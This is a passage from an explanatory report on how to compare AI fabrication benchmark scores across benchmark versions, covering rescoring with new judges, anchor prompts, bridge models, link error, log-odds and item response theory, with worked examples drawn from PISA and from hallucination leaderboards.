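The simplest case is testing a new model on an old benchmark. To add a fifth model to Hung's study, a researcher would send it the same 8,970 prompts at the same settings and run the same program on its answers. The researcher could then make a paired comparison with the four original models even if they were no longer available, because Hung stored their responses.

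### Replacing the judge

When the judge changes, the researcher can run the new judge on every model's stored responses. Hung's program works offline, so rescoring all 35,880 responses with a different tolerance or a corrected database would take no new queries.

The study of invented software packages by Churilov shows what happens when only some of the models get the new judge. In April 2026, Churilov reused prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had given to models released up to mid-2024, to see whether the problem had changed. Rescoring the 2026 responses against the live package registries then lowered all five rates:

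| Model | Invented share of package mentions, old judge | New judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | −0.99 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | −1.32 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | −1.03 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | −1.09 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | −1.08 points |

Churilov concludes that the best 2026 model, at 3.63%, is about level with the best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%, but the 2024 figure comes from the old judge. More than half of the mentions that Churilov removed were correct import statements. Counting such statements as fabrications probably inflated the 2024 rates too, since Churilov followed the earlier study's extraction method. With the old judge for both, Claude Haiku 4.5 is about a percentage point worse than GPT-4 Turbo, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the 2026 models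 because the old package lists were more out of date by then. Rescoring the 2024 responses with the new judge would settle the question.

The new judge also narrowed the gap between the two Claude models from 0.79 points to 0.46, so subtracting the same amount from every old score would not have reproduced the new ones. If a researcher has lost the old responses, it is safer to run the old judge on the new models as well. This requires keeping the old judge, which is easier with a program or an open-weight model than with a model that a company may retire.

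### Anchor prompts

Anchor prompts are prompts that stay exactly the same from one version of a benchmark to the next. They allow a comparison between old and new models even if every other prompt has changed:

1. The researcher chooses anchors with the same mix of regions, indicators and difficulty as the whole benchmark.
2. New models answer the anchors along with the new prompts.
3. The researcher compares old and new models on the anchors alone, using the old models' stored responses and a paired test.
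4. The researcher looks for anchors on which results changed much more than on the others, and tries to find out why.

The number of anchors limits the precision. At a variance of 0.17, the minimum detectable difference is 5.8 points with 400 anchors about different facts and 3.7 points with 1,000, before allowing for variation between countries. New prompts do not help this comparison, because the old models never answered them.

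Anchors have to match word for word. FFT Education Datalab's *Why one word can break your research and why AI won't help* (2025) gives an example from PISA, the international test and survey of 15-year-olds. Most countries asked students how often they had "skipped" a whole school day, but the United States, England and a few others changed the word to "missed", which also covers illness and dentist appointments. The international documentation described the wording as identical, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the new word for a change in truancy. A fabrication benchmark faces the same risk, given that Hung's three wordings of the same facts produced rates up to nine points apart.

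### Bridge models and link error

A bridge model answers both versions of the benchmark in full, with the same settings and judge. The change in its score shows how much harder or easier the new version is. Suppose a researcher runs three bridge models:

| Bridge model | Old version | New version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Q | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| R | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

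The average rise is 6 points. The three rises have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 2.6/√3, or 1.5. With only three models, the t-distribution has two degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors, or 6.6 points, on either side of the average. The interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, which includes zero, so the researcher cannot be sure that the new version is harder.

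Suppose that a retired model, X, fabricated on 30% of the old prompts and a new model, Y, fabricates on 33% of the new ones. Subtracting the average rise converts Y's rate to 27%, 3 points lower than X's. If the standard error of this gap would be 2 points were the shift known exactly, link error raises it to √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval widens from about ±3.9 points to ±4.9.

Link error does not affect comparisons within one version. If another new model, Z, fabricates on 31% of the new prompts, its rate is 2 points higher than Y's whether or not the researcher subtracts 6 points from both. A leaderboard therefore needs wider error bars only when it places converted old scores beside new ones.

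The calculation for X and Y also assumes that Y's score would have risen by the average amount. The bridge models' scores rose by 4 to 9 points, and Y's rise could differ from the average just as much. The table shows how the uncertainty falls with more bridge models, assuming the standard deviation of the rises stays at 2.6 points.

| Bridge models | 95% interval for the average rise | 95% interval for one new model's rise |
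|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±6.6 points | ±13.1 points |
| 5 | ±3.3 points | ±8.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.9 points | ±6.3 points |
| 20 | ±1.2 points | ±5.7 points |

Using more bridge models makes the estimate of the average rise more precise but cannot remove the differences between models. A converted score for a single model is therefore a rough estimate. If X is still available, running it on the new version is much better than converting a score.

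Link errors accumulate when a benchmark changes repeatedly. If each link has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the links contribute a standard error of 2.1 points when comparing the first version with the third, and 3.0 points when comparing the first with the fifth. Errors in the same direction add up faster, so four links that are each one point too high put the fifth version off by four points. Running a few models on both the first and latest versions replaces the chain with a single link.

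### Shifting rates or log-odds

Subtracting percentage points can give impossible results. If a model fabricates on 4% of the new prompts, subtracting 6 points gives −2%. The usual solution is to work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fabrication rate. The bridge models' log-odds rose by 0.23, 0.23 and 0.37, an average of 0.28. Subtracting 0.28 from the log-odds of 4% and converting back gives a rate of 3.1%.

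For Y's rate of 33%, the two methods give 27.0% and 27.2%. The choice matters more for rates far from those of the bridge models, as Churilov's data show. If the five 2026 models linked the old and new judges, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% would become 2.5% with a shift in percentage points and 2.9% with a shift in log-odds. The 2024 open-source models' average of 21.7%, far above any of the five, would become 20.6% or 18.0% respectively. The five models provide no evidence about which conversion is right. A researcher should therefore choose bridge models that cover the whole range of scores, and report both conversions if they disagree.

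### Item response theory

Item response theory extends this approach to many models and prompts at once. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each prompt a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply the prompt separates weak models from strong ones:

probability of not fabricating = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two, so the researcher has to choose the zero point, and also the unit if slopes can vary.

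For a small example, treat each version of a benchmark as one item with a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the old version to 0:

1. A bridge model fabricates on 50% of the old prompts, so its ability is 0. It fabricates on 73% of the new ones, which puts the difficulty of the new version at 1.
2. A retired model took only the old version and fabricated on 27% of the prompts. Its ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1.0.
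3. A new model took only the new version and fabricated on 38%. Its ability is 1 + ln(0.62/0.38), or 1.5.

The new model is better, despite its higher fabrication rate, and its expected rate on the old version is about 18%. With equal slopes, this adjustment is just a shift in log-odds. Item response theory becomes more useful when slopes differ or when each model has answered a different selection of prompts. But estimating both a slope and a difficulty for a new version requires at least two bridge models with different abilities, and estimating them for each of thousands of prompts requires far more models than Hung's four.

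The method assumes that one ability explains all of a model's results, and that a prompt has the same difficulty and slope for every model. It usually also assumes that a model's results on different prompts are independent once its ability is accounted for, which fails when several prompts test the same fact in different words. The assumption of a single ability is the weakest for fabrication, because a change in how often a model guesses instead of refusing would look like a change in its knowledge. Fitting correct answers and refusals separately would show which had changed.

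### How PISA compares results over time

The organizations that run international school tests have used these methods the longest. The OECD, which runs PISA, compares results over time only if successive tests share enough questions, those questions still measure the same thing, and the samples of students are similarly representative.

PISA's common questions work as anchors across countries as well as over time. The statistical model gives each question the same difficulty everywhere unless a country's results clearly do not fit. In that case, according to the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, PISA usually keeps the question but estimates its difficulty separately for that country, so it no longer helps link the country to the others. In 2022, more than 85% of mathematics questions kept their international values in 115 of 125 country-and-language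 groups. In Viet Nam, 34 of the 87 reading questions needed their own values, and the OECD could not establish a strong link to the international reading scale.

Whether to treat such questions separately is partly a matter of judgement. If a question is easier in one country because of a translation error, treating it like the others biases the comparison. But if it is easier because schools there teach the topic well, estimating its difficulty separately removes a real strength from the country's score. The same choice arises in a fabrication benchmark when a new model does unexpectedly well on a few anchors. The model may have learned those facts, which is a real improvement, or its training data may have included the benchmark.

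PISA also changed its methods in 2015. It moved mainly to computers, adopted a more flexible statistical model, and stopped marking unanswered questions at the end of the test as wrong. The last change is similar to excluding refusals when scoring a fabrication benchmark. The OECD kept the scores it had already published and added a link error to the uncertainty of every comparison over time.

To estimate the link error, the OECD rescales old data with the new method and looks at how far each country's average moves. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) describes the link error as a robust standard deviation across countries. It therefore resembles the 2.6-point spread between bridge models in the example more than the 1.5-point standard error of their average. Until 2012, PISA's link error measured how much a trend depended on which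 questions the tests had in common. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, argue that the newer measure reflects different kinds of uncertainty and does not generalize the older one. Anyone who publishes a "link error" for a benchmark should therefore explain how they calculated it.

The latest PISA results suggest how much link error can matter. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that between 2022 and 2025 the average across 35 countries fell by 14 points in reading, 9 in mathematics and 3 in science, and that the fall in science was not significant. If each country's average had a sampling error of about 3 points, the change in the 35-country average would have a sampling error of only 0.7 points, and a three-point fall would be highly significant. Link error is the likely reason it was not, because averaging across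 countries does not reduce an error they all share. For the same reason, testing more new models does not make the link between two versions of a benchmark more precise.

### Linking 38 AI benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to language models. They treated each of 38 benchmarks as a single item and fitted the abilities of 179 models to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which provided the overlap needed for linking. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

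On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. If GPT-4 scored 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula would predict 74% for GPT-5, even if the two models had never been tested on the same benchmark. This method estimates all the abilities together, so adding new scores can change the estimates for old models, whereas PISA keeps its old results fixed. A leaderboard that uses this method should date each set of estimates.

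The formula fit well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, explaining 81% of the variation on average. But a single ability did not explain every result. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. The link between two benchmarks would therefore depend on which developers' models were used to connect them.

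The data also break some of the rules for bridge models. The research group Epoch AI used consistent setups in its tests, but scores from outside sources often came from inconsistent ones.

Estimates are weakest where most scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Their error bars show how far an estimate can move before the overall fit becomes 5% worse, so they are not 95% confidence intervals.

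### A hallucination leaderboard that changed version

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by how often their summaries of an article contain unsupported statements. Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the original leaderboard has tracked these rates since 2023 with the company's own detection model, HHEM. Nearly two years after the launch, Vectara introduced a new version because the best models' scores had become close together.

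The new version kept the task and still used HHEM as the judge. It replaced 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and more technical, and changed the prompt slightly. For a model with a 10% rate, the larger set lowers the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.3.

Vectara reran many of the old models, leaving out those it thought were no longer widely used. The new rates were much higher, which Vectara attributes to the harder articles. But the prompt changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from each change. Vectara could have separated the two effects by running a few models on the new articles with the old prompt.

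The models that Vectara reran could serve as bridge models, but in its announcement the company gives no conversion and calls the new version a new baseline. Readers should therefore compare models only within a version. A model that scored 3% on the old leaderboard is not necessarily better than a model that scored 10% on the new one.

The results also suggest that general ability is a poor basis for linking fabrication benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, which Vectara describes as having top-level reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%.

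### What breaks a link

Anchors stop working if they leak into training data. The prompts Churilov reused had been public since January 2025, so the 2026 models may have trained on them. Churilov notes that this would make the measured fabrication rates too low and that the study had no fresh prompts to check this with.

Leakage can also distort a bridge. If model R in the earlier example had trained on the old prompts, its old rate would be too low and its nine-point rise too large. Converting new scores with the six-point average would then make new models look better than they are. Without R, the average rise is 4.5 points, but the 95% interval from the two remaining models is still ±6.4 points. Researchers should exclude models by a rule set in advance, such as dropping any whose training data ended after the old version became public, and not because their results look odd.

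One check for leaked anchors is to compare a new model's fabrication rates on anchors and on fresh prompts. Suppose it fabricates on 20% of the anchors and 32% of the fresh prompts, while bridge models that could not have seen the anchors have a rate only 6 points higher on the fresh prompts. The remaining 6 points of the new model's 12-point difference may come from leakage. With 400 anchors and 1,000 fresh prompts, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points before adding link error, so this result would justify investigating leakage but would not prove it.

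Facts can also go out of date. Hung tied every fact to a year between 2010 and 2023, so the right answer does not change just because time passes, but agencies revise their figures. If an agency revises a count from 1,000 to 1,150, an answer of 1,000 changes from accurate to fabricated, even with a 10% tolerance. The researcher can rescore all the models against the same edition of the data, or accept either value on anchors so that a model does not lose points for having learned the earlier figure.

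Even questions about facts that never change can become easier for later models. Training data for Llama 4 Maverick ended in August 2024, when statistics for 2023 were still new and few websites had repeated them. A later model will have seen much more text about 2023. Its lower fabrication rate on those facts would reflect better knowledge of 2023, but it might fabricate just as often about the latest year. A benchmark can test for this separately by using facts that were equally old when each model's training data ended.

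Retired models cannot answer new prompts, and their stored responses can be reused only for the anchor prompts or for scoring by a new judge. Researchers therefore have to run bridge models on the new prompts before those models are retired. Downloaded open-weight models are the safest choice because no company can withdraw or change the researcher's copy.

Models that almost never fabricate are a poor choice for linking scores because changes in their log-odds are estimated imprecisely. If a model's count rises from 2 fabrications in 1,000 prompts to 4, its log-odds rise by 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.87 if the two sets of prompts are separate. A rise from 200 to 240 gives a change of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.11. Older or smaller models with moderate rates often give a more precise link than the best current models, but that link may not hold for those models.

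### Public, hidden and rotating prompts

| Design | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Anyone can repeat the test and compare models directly | Later models may train on it |
| Fixed hidden set | Direct comparisons with less risk of leakage | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Rotating set | Fresh prompts limit the effect of leakage | Comparisons over time need anchors or bridge models |

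Vectara posted the articles for its older leaderboard on a public website but keeps the new ones hidden. A hidden set is not completely secret, because every test through an API sends the prompts to the company that runs the model. The maintainers can let outside auditors inspect the set. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of it, so that anyone who later sees the prompts can confirm that they have not changed.

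Rotation can be gradual. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 facts and replaces a quarter of them in each edition. Models from different editions can then be compared directly on the facts that both answered:

| Editions apart | Facts in common | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 500 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 250 | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 0 | Requires a link |

PISA keeps some questions secret and rotates others out. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the test's designers released some questions to the public and rearranged the rest with as few changes as possible. A fabrication benchmark could similarly keep a permanent hidden set of anchor prompts, replace the other prompts in each edition, and publish the retired ones. Running the same two or three open-weight models on every edition would cost little and would provide a second way to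 link scores if the anchors leaked.
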